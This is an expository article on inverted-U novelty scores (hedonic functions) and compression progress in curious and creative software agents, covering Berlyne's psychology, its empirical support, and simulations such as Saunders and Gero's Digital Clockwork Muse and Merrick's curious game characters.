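# Inverted-U novelty scores and compression progress in creative and curious agents

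## The inverted-U curve of pleasure and its adoption in computing

Some computer programs make pictures, melodies or designs and score their own products, while others explore an environment and score what they find. In both cases the programmer may have no example of a good result, so the score has to be based on something the program can compute by itself. Researchers have built two families of such scores. One compares each new item with those the program has already encountered and is highest for moderate novelty. Near-copies and very strange items both score low, so a graph of the score against novelty looks like an upside-down U. The other family, which goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewards the program for getting better at predicting or compressing its data.

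The inverted U came into computing from experimental psychology, where it described human pleasure. Psychologists had been testing it, on and off, for about a century when the design researchers Rob Saunders and John Gero built it into software in 2001.

### From intensity to arousal potential

In 1874 the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed that the pleasantness of a sensation depends on its strength. As a stimulus grows from too weak to notice, its pleasantness rises to a peak, then falls through indifference to displeasure. Salt in soup follows this pattern, known as the Wundt curve, but even some simple sensations fit it less well. Bitterness mostly gets more unpleasant from the start, while the pleasantness of sweetness rises to a maximum and then hardly falls.

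Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, kept the shape of the curve but changed the variable on its horizontal axis to what he called arousal potential, the capacity of a stimulus to excite whoever meets it. As Wu (2015) recounts in *Computational Curiosity*, Berlyne wanted to know which stimulus a person responds to when several compete for attention. His answer relied on what he called collative variables, properties that an observer can judge only by comparing one thing with another, chiefly novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict. Together with simpler properties such as loudness or brightness, they make up arousal potential. In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), he applied the idea to art, arguing that people like works with a moderate level of arousal potential because too little bores them and too much repels them.

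Berlyne explained the inverted U by two systems in the brain. A reward system responds to fairly low arousal potential and produces pleasure. An aversion system produces displeasure and starts to respond only at a higher level. A person feels the sum of the two. Between the two thresholds only the reward system is active, so pleasure rises. Above the aversion threshold, displeasure offsets more and more of the pleasure, so the sum peaks and then falls below zero. In this account the peak comes only from adding the two responses, so raising the aversion threshold also raises the most pleasant level of arousal potential.

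### Novelty, surprise, complexity and habituation

Berlyne's variables are easy to confuse with one another. Suppose someone lives in a flat with thin walls and their neighbour is learning the piano.

According to Wu's summary, Berlyne gave three criteria for novelty. A stimulus is less novel the more often a person has encountered it, the more recently they encountered it, and the more closely it resembles other things they know. For example, a tune the listener has never heard is highly novel, and one they last heard two years ago is still somewhat novel.

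Surprise requires an expectation. If a neighbour plays a tune that the listener knows by heart and hits a wrong note in the last bar, the listener is surprised because their prediction failed, even though both the tune and the note are familiar. A wholly unfamiliar tune may cause less surprise, because the listener has no particular prediction about it.

Complexity is the variety within a stimulus. A fugue is more complex than a scale played with one finger, even after a hundred hearings. For Berlyne, complexity depends on the number of distinguishable elements, how much they differ, and how far a person perceives several of them as one unit. The last of these varies with the listener, since a trained listener hears a chord where another hears four notes.

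Habituation is the fall in response to something met repeatedly. By the third week the listener no longer notices the scale at all.

If all these things feed one quantity, arousal potential, there ought to be a way to add them up. Yanagisawa (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential*, proposed one for novelty and complexity. An observer receives sensory data x and infers a hidden cause θ. The information in the data is −log p(x), so that improbable data carry more of it. This quantity splits exactly in two:

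−log p(x) = KL[p(θ|x) ‖ p(θ)] + E[−log p(x|θ)]

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) compares the observer's beliefs before and after seeing the data. Yanagisawa interprets it as perceived novelty. The other term, an average over the revised beliefs, grows when even those beliefs explain the data poorly. Yanagisawa interprets this term as perceived complexity, and identifies the sum of the two terms with Berlyne's arousal potential.

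### How well the curve holds for people

Yanagisawa then tested for an inverted U in people's ratings. Twenty university students rated 48 butterfly outlines for unfamiliarity, complexity and beauty on nine-point scales. Yanagisawa averaged the ratings for each outline, added unfamiliarity (the measure of novelty) to complexity, and fitted curves relating that sum to beauty. An inverted parabola accounted for 58% of the variation in average beauty, while a straight line accounted for less than 0.5%.

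The hump is clear, but it was fitted to an average across students. Averaging hides disagreement between people, and disagreement about taste is large. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, shared taste explains only about a tenth of how much people like abstract art. Twenty people with quite different individual curves could still produce the 58%.

*Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords* (Sreenivasan, 2013) measured the novelty of American films released between 1929 and 1998, using plot keywords added by users of the Internet Movie Database. A keyword counted as surprising if few earlier films shared it, and a film's novelty was the average surprise of its keywords, scaled from 0 to 1. Revenue plotted against novelty resembled the Wundt curve, but revenue is a rough stand-in for pleasure because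 people pay before they see the film.

The inverted U has the longest record in music research. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, sorted 57 studies from 115 years and found 50 compatible with the inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. This count favors the model, but Chmiel and Schubert accept a segment of the curve as well as the whole, so a study in which liking only rises can count as the left side of a curve whose right side was not sampled. For example, in their own experiment, *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, 94 people heard five pieces ten times each over three weeks. Liking followed an inverted U against rated unusualness and against complexity, and rose in a straight line with familiarity. Chmiel and Schubert counted all of these results as consistent with Berlyne. A model that allows a rise, a fall or an inverted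 U is hard to refute unless the experimenter predicts beforehand where the peak should lie.

Some results do not fit even this reading. If people get used to complex music, repetition should increase their liking for it and make simple music stale. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) report that liking rose for simple music too. *Emptying rooms*, by Chmiel and Schubert, cites a few studies of extreme music in which ratings stayed near the minimum however often people heard it. Habituation should have raised those ratings towards the peak of the curve.

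The shape of the curve also depends on which word the experimenter uses for pleasure. In one experiment in *Berlyne Revisited*, 77 women without musical training rated 92 short excerpts, some for beauty, some for pleasantness and some for liking. With familiarity held constant, beauty ratings followed an inverted U as complexity increased, while pleasantness ratings fell and liking ratings rose. This seems to conflict with the Encyclopedia's statement that ratings of pleasure, liking and beauty are almost impossible to tell apart. But ratings can correlate strongly overall and still change differently with complexity, which may be what happened here.

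The most recent tests do not settle whether preference follows an inverted U. In *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026) let 32 people move among three floor mats and 12 budgerigars among three perches, and measured their behaviour before asking the people for their opinions. Standing or perching on a spot switched on its sound, except for one silent spot in each session. The sounds were rapid tones in one of three arrangements: a pattern that repeated forever, a pattern that changed after every four repetitions, or random order. Of these, both species stayed longest with the changing pattern. The birds averaged 109 seconds a visit with it, 94 with the fixed pattern and 79 with random tones, though they preferred silence to all three. For people the averages were 6.3, 5.5 and 6.1 seconds, so their preference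 for the changing pattern over random tones was slight, and the men showed none. Bellmann and colleagues acknowledge that three levels of complexity are too few to trace a curve.

When the same people later rated the sounds, they liked all three about equally. They also rated the random tones about as predictable as the changing patterns, although a statistical model of the sequences had assigned the random tones nearly twice as much information per tone. Bellmann and colleagues compare the effect to rain, which sounds steady overall even though nobody can predict when each drop will fall. The complexity a program computes can evidently differ from the complexity a person hears, especially when the signal is close to noise.

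Enjoyment of photographs may not follow an inverted U at all. *Less is more* (Tang, Cunningham and Walther, 2025) used ratings by 1,118 people of nearly 5,000 images of everyday objects and scenes. People enjoyed an image less the more units it activated in a neural network trained to recognise objects, though the correlation was weak (−0.16). Brain scans of four people showed an even weaker relationship in the same direction. Tang and colleagues do not present this as a refutation of Berlyne. They set out to test only the effect of the effort needed to process an image, and they accept that boredom must make some easily processed images less enjoyable, since a blank white room takes almost no effort to see but nobody enjoys looking at it.

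The evidence for the inverted U is fairly good in music and patchier for pictures, where Krpan (2022) reports that extensive tests of the preference for medium complexity have had mixed results. The evidence for Berlyne's arousal mechanism is worse. Studies that compare arousal directly with pleasure have generally failed to find the peak in the middle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most researchers have abandoned the arousal theory. Chmiel and Schubert, who defend the curve, concede that the theory may have problems. A newer explanation is that the pleasure comes from learning.

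### What programmers took and what they left out

An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. The reward usually measures success at an outside task, such as points in a game. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own state of knowledge, for instance from how unfamiliar the latest observation is. Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher gave such a reward to characters in a virtual world. As Wu describes the system, each character treats a change in its surroundings as an event, compares it with stored past events, lowers the novelty of events that keep recurring, and passes the result through a Wundt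 curve, whose output is the reward.

Wu's general scheme for curious software simplifies Berlyne's theory to two steps. The software computes a level of stimulation, then converts it into a level of interest using a rule called a hedonic function. In Saunders and Gero's agents, this function subtracts one S-shaped curve from another, and the two curves represent Berlyne's reward and aversion systems.

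These agents have no equivalent of an excited body or brain, and a computed novelty value replaces arousal potential. This may be no great loss, given how badly the arousal mechanism has fared in experiments. But the substitution narrows the theory, because Berlyne added several variables together, while Saunders and Gero's agents use only novelty, which they measure by comparing a design with those they have stored. Some programmers also dropped the downward half of the curve. Luís Macedo and Amílcar Cardoso built exploring agents that use novelty directly as the measure of curiosity, so the most novel object in view is always the most attractive.

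Hedonic functions also leave out usefulness. Researchers commonly define a creative product as one that is both novel and useful. *Creativity Is Optimal Novelty and Maximal Positive Affect* (Schubert, 2021) explains that usefulness is a poor criterion for art, because nobody can say who should decide what a painting is useful for, or how. It proposes requiring pleasure instead, together with an intermediate degree of novelty. Pleasure here comes from the spread of activation through a person's network of associated ideas, so an artefact (anything an agent produces and scores) could be suitably novel and still fail to please. A hedonic function has no such separate test, because it calculates liking from novelty. An agent that used one to design chairs would give two equally unusual chairs the same score even if one of them collapsed when someone sat on it.

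## How a hedonic function scores an artefact

An agent first turns an artefact into a list of numbers, compares the list with its memory, and expresses the difference as a novelty value. The hedonic function then converts that value into a score. The agent acts on the score and updates its memory, so the same artefact will get a lower novelty value next time.

The list of numbers might hold the brightness of each pixel in a drawing or the pitch of each note in a melody. Later steps use only the numbers, so one method can work on very different subjects. In *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity*, Saunders applied the method to straight-edged drawings, Spirograph patterns, evolved images and doorways that must let large crowds through.

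Agents also use the score in different ways. A design agent can use it to choose its next design action, and a reinforcement learning agent can use it as a reward. *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* describes a third use, in a simulated meeting room that adapts to the people in it. Trial and error would be a nuisance in a meeting, so the room learns from examples of what people do and uses the score to choose which ones.

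### Measuring the distance from memory

Saunders and Gero's agents keep their memory in a self-organising map, which is a grid of units. Each unit holds a list of numbers the same length as an artefact's description, and represents a typical artefact blended from several the agent has seen. When a new artefact arrives, the agent finds the unit whose numbers are closest to its description, called the best-matching unit. The agent uses the distance between the two, called the unit's error, as the artefact's novelty.

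The agent then moves the best-matching unit part of the way towards the new artefact, and its neighbours on the grid a smaller distance. Suppose two numbers describe each artefact, the best-matching unit holds (2, 3) and the new artefact is (5, 7). The artefact's novelty is 5, the straight-line distance between the two points. If the unit moves a tenth of the way, it ends up at (2.3, 3.4), and the same artefact has a novelty of 4.5 when it next appears. After many artefacts, most units lie near the kinds of artefact the agent meets often, and neighbouring units represent similar kinds.

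A simpler method stores every item whole and measures a new item's distance from the nearest stored one. Macedo and Cardoso's exploring agents do this with objects. As Wu explains, the agent represents each object as a graph, converts the graph into a numerical code and counts the positions at which that code differs from each stored object's code (the Hamming distance). The smallest count is the object's novelty. An object therefore has zero novelty from its second appearance onwards, whereas with a map its novelty falls gradually.

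The two kinds of memory are closely related. In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010), the robot adds a new unit to its memory whenever a sensor reading lies more than a set distance from all existing units. If that distance is zero, every distinct reading gets its own unit, so the robot simply stores examples.

Both methods capture how closely an item resembles earlier ones, but Berlyne also thought that novelty depends on how often and how recently a person has met something. Merrick and Maher added these with a model of habituation that Stanley published in 1976. Habituation had already proved useful in robots: Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis*, used it to filter out stimuli a robot had met before, leaving the new ones for it to respond to. Stanley's model is a differential equation:

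τ dN/dt = α[N(0) − N(t)] − ς(t)

Here N(t) is the current novelty of a stimulus and N(0) is its starting value. The term ς(t) is 1 while the stimulus is present and 0 while it is absent. The constant α sets the strength of recovery, and τ sets how quickly novelty changes. While the stimulus is present, ς lowers novelty. When it is absent, only the recovery term remains, and novelty returns towards N(0).

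In *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, Merrick (2008) used a starting novelty of 1, an α of 1.05 and a τ of 3.3 for habituation. Solving the equation with these values gives a novelty of 0.41 after three time steps of continuous exposure and 0.09 after ten, with a floor just below 0.05. Merrick and Maher give each unit of a self-organising map its own novelty value. Similar events share a unit, so the agent habituates to them together.

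### Subtracting one S-curve from another

The hedonic function that Saunders set out in 2002 is the difference between two sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start near zero, rise, and level off. One represents reward and the other punishment. If both have a height and a slope of 1, the score for novelty n is

h(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−(n − n₁))) − 1/(1 + e^(−(n − n₂)))

where n₁ is the threshold of the reward curve and n₂, which is larger, is the threshold of the punishment curve. Wu calls the thresholds the minimum novelty to be rewarded and the minimum to be punished. This is slightly misleading, because a sigmoid has already reached half its height at its threshold.

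Suppose n₁ = 8 and n₂ = 14. For an artefact with a novelty of 11, the reward is 0.953 and the punishment 0.047, so the score is about 0.905. This is the highest score, so 11 is the agent's preferred novelty. For a near-copy with a novelty of 3, the reward and punishment are both close to 0, and the score is about 0.007. A very strange artefact with a novelty of 19 also scores about 0.007, because a punishment of 0.993 nearly cancels a reward of almost 1.

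Neither score is negative. When the reward and punishment curves have equal heights, they cancel as novelty increases, and the score falls towards zero without crossing it. The agent is therefore indifferent to extremely novel artefacts, whereas in the psychological theory pleasure turns into displeasure at high levels of arousal potential. Reproducing this aversion requires a punishment curve that is higher than the reward curve. The table shows the effect of a punishment curve with a height of 1.5.

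| Novelty | Score with equal heights | Score with punishment height 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 8 | 0.498 | 0.496 |
| 11 | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| 14 | 0.498 | 0.248 |
| 19 | 0.007 | −0.490 |

The score now turns negative at a novelty of about 14.7 and approaches −0.5 for extreme novelty. The change also moves the peak from 11 to about 10.8.

Whether the sign matters depends on what the agent does with the score. If it picks the best of ten drawings, only their order matters, so adding the same amount to every score would change nothing. In reinforcement learning, the sign can determine whether the agent acts at all. Merrick found this with a crab-like Lego robot that learned only from its interest score and took no random actions to explore. In one version, the score for a very familiar posture fell almost to zero but stayed positive. The robot's estimates for untried postures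 started at zero, so its starting posture always had a slightly higher value, and it never moved. She fixed this by making the score negative for very familiar postures. When the reward and punishment slopes are equal, raising the punishment curve cannot make the score negative for familiar items alone. The ratio of reward to punishment is greatest at low novelty, so a punishment curve high enough to give familiar items a negative score (about 403 times as high as the reward curve in the worked example) would give every other item a negative score too.

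An artefact's score also changes as the agent's memory changes. The artefact with a novelty of 19 initially scores 0.007. If the agent's best-matching unit moves a tenth of the way towards it at each showing, its novelty falls to about 11.2 after five showings and its score rises to 0.90. After ten showings, the novelty is 6.6 and the score has dropped to 0.20. The hedonic function stays the same throughout, so the score rises and then falls only because the memory has changed.

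### Curious characters in a game village

Merrick and Maher's game characters combine the map, habituation and the curve. They are non-player characters, such as shopkeepers, smiths and guards, which a game's software controls, usually by fixed rules. If a curious character uses a pick at the mine, for instance, it scores the event of its inventory gaining one unit of iron ore.

Merrick doubles the novelty value so that it runs from 0 to 2, sets the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, and gives both curves a height of 1 and a slope of 10. An event with the maximum novelty then scores 0.007. Under continuous exposure, habituation lowers its novelty, and its score peaks at 0.987 between the second and third time steps. She describes the most interesting events as similar to earlier ones yet different, but with these settings repetition alone also makes a highly novel event interesting.

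She tested the characters in a simulated village with a mine, a smithy, a forest and a carpenter's shop. They could learn 53 tasks, such as cutting timber or forging weapons. A task counted as learned once a character could repeat it in a fairly constant number of actions. Over 20 runs of 50,000 time steps, characters rewarded for interesting events learned about 20 tasks on average before they stopped learning new ones. A comparison group learned about five. The program rewarded each character in that group for repeating a single goal task, which it occasionally replaced with whatever the character was doing at the time.

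Two characters with identical software also developed different trades. One mostly mined ore and forged weapons, and the other cut timber and made furniture. When Merrick introduced monsters that broke the forge and the lathe, the curious characters learned between 7 and 12 new behaviours, such as killing a monster or running away from it.

These results do not show that the inverted U was responsible. The comparison characters lacked both the curve and any memory of past events beyond the current goal, and Merrick attributes the difference in the number of tasks to the memory. A fairer test would have given the comparison characters the same map and habituation but rewarded them directly for novelty.

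### What the formula leaves to the designer

Each of the two sigmoids has a height, a slope and a threshold, so the designer must choose six numbers, and cannot choose them independently. In the worked example, moving the thresholds from six units apart to two would lower the highest possible score from 0.905 to 0.46, because punishment would set in before the reward had risen far. With the original thresholds but slopes of 10 instead of 1, the hump would become a plateau, and every artefact with a novelty between about 8.5 and 13.5 would score close to 1. The agent would still reject extremes, but it would hardly distinguish between moderately novel artefacts. Merrick warns that getting a particular variety or complexity of behaviour from her characters would probably require careful tuning for each environment.

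The thresholds also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose an agent compares images pixel by pixel, using straight-line distance, and its designer doubles the width and height of every image. Each pixel becomes four identical ones, so every distance doubles even though the pictures look the same. An image with a novelty of 11 now has a novelty of 22, and its score drops from 0.905 to 0.0003. Copying the thresholds from one program to another therefore preserves the agent's preferences only if both programs measure novelty in the same way. Habituation avoids this particular problem because its values always lie between 0 and 1.

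The choice of features probably matters most, since it determines which differences the agent can detect. If a musician plays a familiar melody three semitones higher, an agent whose features are pitches will detect a change in every note and treat the melody as new, while an agent whose features are the intervals between successive notes will detect no change and assign zero novelty. The two agents would disagree even if they had the same hedonic function with the same six parameters. Adjusting the curve can't correct this, because the information is lost before the curve is applied.

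### Fitting the curve to people's ratings

The six parameters can be estimated from human judgements instead of chosen by hand. *Generating Persuasive Visual Storylines for Promotional Videos* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) does this for short videos that advertise clothes and accessories, using a method called the Learnable Wundt Curve. The method uses Saunders's formula, starts from rough parameter values, and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the gap between the predicted scores and people's ratings.

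The horizontal axis measures what Liu and colleagues call stimulus intensity. They compute it from three features of each shot: how much it differs from the previous shot, how attractive people will find it, and how emotionally arousing it will be. A separate neural network predicts each of the last two. The program sums each feature over the sequence, weighting earlier and later shots differently, and combines the three totals. The result is closer to Berlyne's arousal potential than to the novelty value in Saunders and Gero's agents, which is the distance from an agent's memory. Because intensity combines several features, the method has to learn their weights as well as the shape of the curve, for a total of 13 parameters.

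Thirty-three people rated the persuasiveness of 20 videos on a five-point scale, and Liu and colleagues used each video's average rating as training data. The fitted curve had a mean squared error of 0.117. Three general-purpose neural networks for sequences, given the same features, had errors of 0.147 to 0.156, although they had 28 to 100 parameters.

This comparison is weak evidence for the inverted U. Liu and colleagues measured the error on the same 20 videos they had used for training. They argued that overfitting was unlikely because the curve has a fixed shape and few parameters, but 13 parameters is a lot for 20 averaged ratings. The shape is also less fixed than it seems, because the curve only rises if the height of the punishment curve shrinks to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues do not report the fitted values, so a reader cannot check whether the curve peaks within the range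 of the videos. A network with 100 parameters should be able to reproduce 20 numbers almost exactly, so its larger error suggests that its training went badly. Liu and colleagues themselves suspect that the networks had too little data to find good weights.

They also tested the complete system on new material. It grouped similar shots and then searched for the sequence with the highest predicted score. In 1,103 pairwise comparisons, 67 people gave its videos an average score of 0.79, against 0.72 for the best competing method. That result does not depend on the training videos. However, the competing methods differed in their features and in how they arranged the shots, so the result cannot show how much the curve contributed.

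Fitting a curve at least makes the designer's assumptions testable. With enough ratings, a researcher could hold some back, fit both a humped curve and a rising one to the rest, and see which better predicts the held-back ratings. The result would still apply only to the chosen features and to an average viewer. Liu and colleagues noticed that their participants disagreed about what makes a good video, as some wanted attractive models and others wanted close-ups of the product.

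### Maximising novelty and setting a minimum

Maximising novelty is a simpler rule that is easy to mistake for a hedonic function. An agent that follows it uses the novelty value itself as the score. Given artefacts with novelties of 3, 11 and 19, it picks the one with 19, while the agent in the worked example picks the one with 11. Wu describes a robot of this kind, built by Ogino and colleagues, that learned words for objects. It multiplied a measure of how rarely it had seen an object's features by a measure of how little it knew about them, then chose the object with the highest product. Its curiosity sped up its learning in a setting where a caregiver named the objects.

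A novelty threshold accepts any artefact whose novelty reaches a set minimum. With a minimum of 8, it would reject the artefact at 3 and accept those at 11 and 19 without preferring either. This rule can stop an agent from repeating itself, but it has no upper limit and no preferred novelty. Saunders's formula comes close to this rule if the punishment height is zero and the reward curve is very steep.

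A punishment curve is added because the most novel items may be accidents from which an agent can learn nothing. Merrick gave this reason for choosing interest over novelty in her game characters, and later tested it with the Lego robot. Some robots received novelty as their reward and others received interest, computed with an inverted U that turned negative for very familiar postures. Each version ran five times for about half an hour. Neither reward taught the robot to walk, and Merrick found no statistically significant difference in the number of distinct behaviour cycles learned. She concluded that novelty worked at least as well as interest, even though the robot's sensors were noisy.

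Five runs per version could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference. Still, Merrick's explanation is plausible: random sensor readings are novel, but no particular one recurs often enough for the robot to learn the action that preceded it. Reinforcement learning protects against noise in this way because it needs repeated rewards to establish a behaviour. A design program that keeps the highest-scoring picture from each batch lacks this protection, because a noisy picture needs only one high score to be selected.

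## Societies of agents that seek intermediate novelty

A design agent that works alone only has to satisfy its own hedonic function, but human artists also depend on what other people find interesting. In *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), the psychologist Colin Martindale imagined a society that ostracises anyone who breaks its Law of Novelty by repeating a word or a deed. He believed that artists live under a milder version of this law, because the public soon ignores work that repeats what came before, and he looked for its effects in the history of poetry and painting. Saunders and Gero tried to produce similar effects with software agents in *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001).

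The agents in these societies are both artists and audience. The idea comes from a theory by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, which *Creative Systems, Agents and Societies* (Linkola, 2022) summarises. In this theory, an individual produces something new, a field of experts such as critics and curators decides whether to keep it, and the works they keep form a domain from which later individuals learn. Creativity depends on all three, so studying the artist alone would miss most of it.

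### How the agents make, judge and exchange images

Each agent evolves abstract images. A mathematical formula turns the coordinates of every pixel into a colour, and the agent makes a new image by changing the formula behind an earlier one. To judge an image, the agent reduces it to an edge map of 32 by 32 pixels, with edge pixels set to 1 and all others to 0. The image's novelty is the distance between this edge map and the closest unit of the agent's self-organising map. The agent then passes the novelty value through its hedonic function.

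An edge map has 1,024 pixels. Two maps that disagree at every pixel are √1,024 = 32 apart, so novelty runs from 0 to 32. Squaring a novelty value gives only the approximate number of pixels that differ, because the units hold averages of several images. A preferred novelty of 11 therefore corresponds to images that differ from the agent's closest memory at about 121 pixels, or 12% of the image.

*Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems* (Motz, 2025) reproduces Saunders's later account of the rules for how the agents interact. At each step, an agent first scores the images that others have sent it. It adds each image to its memory and sends the score back to the sender as credit. If the score is high enough, it also puts the image in a shared archive, which represents Csikszentmihalyi's domain. An agent can't archive its own new work, so every image in the archive has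 interested an agent other than its sender. If a received image scores higher than the agent's current one, the agent adopts it as its new starting point.

The agent then makes a new image from its current one, and sends it to another agent if the score passes a second threshold. Finally, it updates a running average of its interest:

S ← αS + (1 − α)h

Here h is the score of the agent's current image, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If S falls below a boredom threshold, the agent fetches an image from the archive and adopts it if it scores higher than the current one.

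These rules include no central judge or fixed standard of quality. The sender's identity also makes no difference. Unlike a famous painter, an agent that has earned a lot of credit gets no advantage when it sends another image.

### Preferred novelty and the complexity of the images

Saunders and Gero first tested whether an agent's preferred novelty affects what its images look like. They ran groups of three agents for 50 steps, varied the preferred novelty N between groups, and measured the complexity of the images by their fractal dimension. The usual way to estimate this is to cover an image with a grid, count the squares that contain part of an edge, then repeat with smaller squares. Halving the width of the squares doubles the count for a straight line, which has a dimension of 1, and quadruples it for a filled area, which has a dimension of 2. Tangled or crinkled edges have dimensions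 in between.

Groups that preferred more novelty produced more complex images, and Saunders and Gero fitted the line 0.1N + 0.3 to the results. The table gives the line's values for the novelty preferences they used in this and their other experiments.

| Preferred novelty N | Approximate number of differing pixels | Fractal dimension on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.9 |
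| 11 | 121 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 225 | 1.8 |
| 19 | 361 | 2.2 |

The line can't hold over this whole range, because it passes 2 at N = 17 and no flat image has a dimension above 2. At the other end, a dimension below 1 would mean the edges had broken up into scattered dots.

The line also disagrees with Saunders and Gero's own later result. In their experiment on cliques, the images from a group with a preferred novelty of 6 had a dimension of about 1.4, while the line gives 0.9. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even if the line's two coefficients were rounded to one decimal place, the original line would give less than 1.25. The line gives 1.4 for agents that prefer a novelty of 11. The conditions were different, since the agents in the clique experiment also received images from a group with another preference. But chance could easily account for much of the difference, because there were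 three agents per group and 50 steps, and the images in a run aren't independent, since each one descends from earlier ones.

The general direction of the result is more believable than the formula, but it may depend heavily on the novelty measure. The number of pixels at which two edge maps differ can't exceed their combined number of edge pixels. A difference of 361 pixels therefore requires at least 361 edge pixels across the two maps, while a difference of nine is possible between two almost empty images. Agents that prefer high novelty therefore have to make images with many edges, and such images tend to have a high fractal dimension. A different measure, such as one based on colour, might show a weaker relationship or none.

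### Credit and ostracism

To simulate the Law of Novelty, Saunders and Gero put ten agents with a preferred novelty of 11 in a population with others that preferred 3 or 19. The ten earned an average of 5.57 credit, and the others earned none.

Saunders and Gero's version of the law is stricter than Martindale's. Martindale's law penalizes only repetition, so the agent that preferred 19 should have complied with it. The downward half of the hedonic function also penalizes changing too much, so an artist in this society has to innovate at about the rate the others like.

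It's less clear whether the outsiders failed because of how much novelty they preferred or because they were in a minority. If the agents had ignored the images and given credit only to agents that shared their preference, the ten would still have earned credit from one another and the outsiders would have earned none. A useful control would have put one agent that prefers 11 among ten that prefer 3. If it also earned nothing, the simulation would show that agents with an unusual preference fail, whatever that preference is.

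The ten agents had to produce images that were moderately novel to each other, without knowing one another's preferences. Each agent measures novelty against its own memory, so an image that is moderately novel to its maker could be a near-copy of one the receiver has already seen. The agents exchanged images, which made their memories more alike, and this is a plausible reason they succeeded.

Another reason the agent that preferred 19 failed is that it moved on so quickly. Repeated showings can make even a very strange image interesting, as in the earlier worked example, so an agent that kept sending the same image might eventually have earned credit. The agent that preferred 19 was instead already looking for its next strange image while the others were still getting used to the last one.

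### Cliques

In their last experiment, Saunders and Gero divided the population into two groups, one with a preferred novelty of 6 and the other of about 15. Agents gave credit to members of their own group in every case but one. Saunders and Gero called the groups cliques and compared them to schools of artists that appreciate their own members' work and take little notice of anyone else's.

The agents had no rule for forming groups, but the two preferences made a split very likely. On the scale of the novelty measure, one group was looking for changes of about 36 pixels and the other for changes of about 225. Further experiments would need to vary the gap between the preferences to find where the population stops splitting. Two groups with preferences of 10 and 11 would presumably behave as one.

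The single payment between the cliques may be important, since in human art an idea borrowed from another school can matter a great deal. But one event isn't enough to show how often such exchanges happen or whether they change what the receiving clique does next.

### What such a simulation can show about human art

Linkola describes the standards for models in this kind of research, known as computational social creativity. A model has to demonstrate a mechanism, should be simple enough for other researchers to reproduce, and ideally suggests new hypotheses. It can be useful even if its agents are nothing like people, because researchers can use it to study possible forms of creativity.

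The Digital Clockwork Muse shows that ostracism and cliques can arise, without anyone organising them, among agents that only score images for novelty and share the ones they like. But several other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Human artists form groups because they live in the same city, went to the same school or sell through the same dealer. The model includes none of these factors, so it can't rule them out.

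Saunders and Gero also gave every agent an inverted-U hedonic function and a preferred level of novelty that never changes. This assumes the part of the theory that is hardest to establish for people. The agents' behaviour therefore shows what would follow if people preferred moderate novelty, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The model suggests that people who like similar amounts of novelty should tend to support one another's work, even when their styles differ. To test this, researchers could use one set of works to estimate how much novelty each critic prefers, then check whether the estimates predict which critics agree about another set. This would be a much harder test of the model than showing that a simulation looks like an art world.

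### Spirograph agents with no upper limit

A society of agents may be productive without an upper limit on novelty. Linkola, Takala and Toivonen (2016), in *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems*, removed the limit and let their agents maximise novelty. The agents draw spirographs, the looping patterns made by a pen fixed to a gear that rolls around another gear. The radius of the moving gear and the pen's distance from the gear's centre determine each pattern. Each agent has a pair of these values as its current position and explores by trying nearby pairs.

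In the standard set-up, each of 16 agents tries 16 nearby patterns per round and picks the most novel. Novelty is the distance to the nearest of the 32 patterns in the agent's memory, measured without a self-organising map. The agents then control what enters a shared archive in three ways. In self-criticism, an agent withholds its own pattern if the novelty is below a threshold, usually 3.2. In a veto, any agent can reject another's pattern if its novelty is too low when measured against the rejecting agent's memory. The agents then vote, and the surviving pattern with the highest average novelty enters the archive. At most one pattern enters per round, and the run ends when the archive holds 200.

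Linkola and colleagues measured each pattern's distance from the nearest earlier one in the archive. Societies of two or more agents averaged 3.5 to 3.9, while a sample of 200 random spirographs averaged 1.14. This comparison favors the agents because they look at 256 patterns per round for at least 200 rounds, so they choose their 200 from more than 50,000. The veto also rejects patterns that score below 3.2 by the agents' own measure, which makes a high average almost inevitable.

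A fairer comparison is with a program that had no agents, sampled patterns from the whole space, kept the entire archive in memory, and applied the same threshold. Societies of about four or more agents matched or beat it for novelty, and those with up to about 16 also needed fewer rounds. This is a real advantage because no single agent had the whole archive in memory.

Raising the veto threshold had a large effect on the novelty of the archive, while raising the self-criticism threshold on its own had only a small one. Using both gave practically the same novelty as using the veto alone. Self-criticism was still useful because it reduced the number of patterns that the whole society had to judge.

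But a strict veto can almost stop the society from adding patterns to its archive. When the threshold reached 3.84, only about one pattern passed every two rounds, and the number of rounds needed to fill the archive rose steeply. Spirographs rarely differ by more than about 4.5, so the agents were running out of patterns that could pass. Linkola and colleagues found a similar turning point when their agents searched an image for different colours.

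Agents also benefited from copying a few archived patterns into memory every round, which cut the number of rounds by about a third. But agents that replaced their whole memory with archived patterns lost the record of their own work and started repeating it, and the average novelty of a single agent's output fell by about half.

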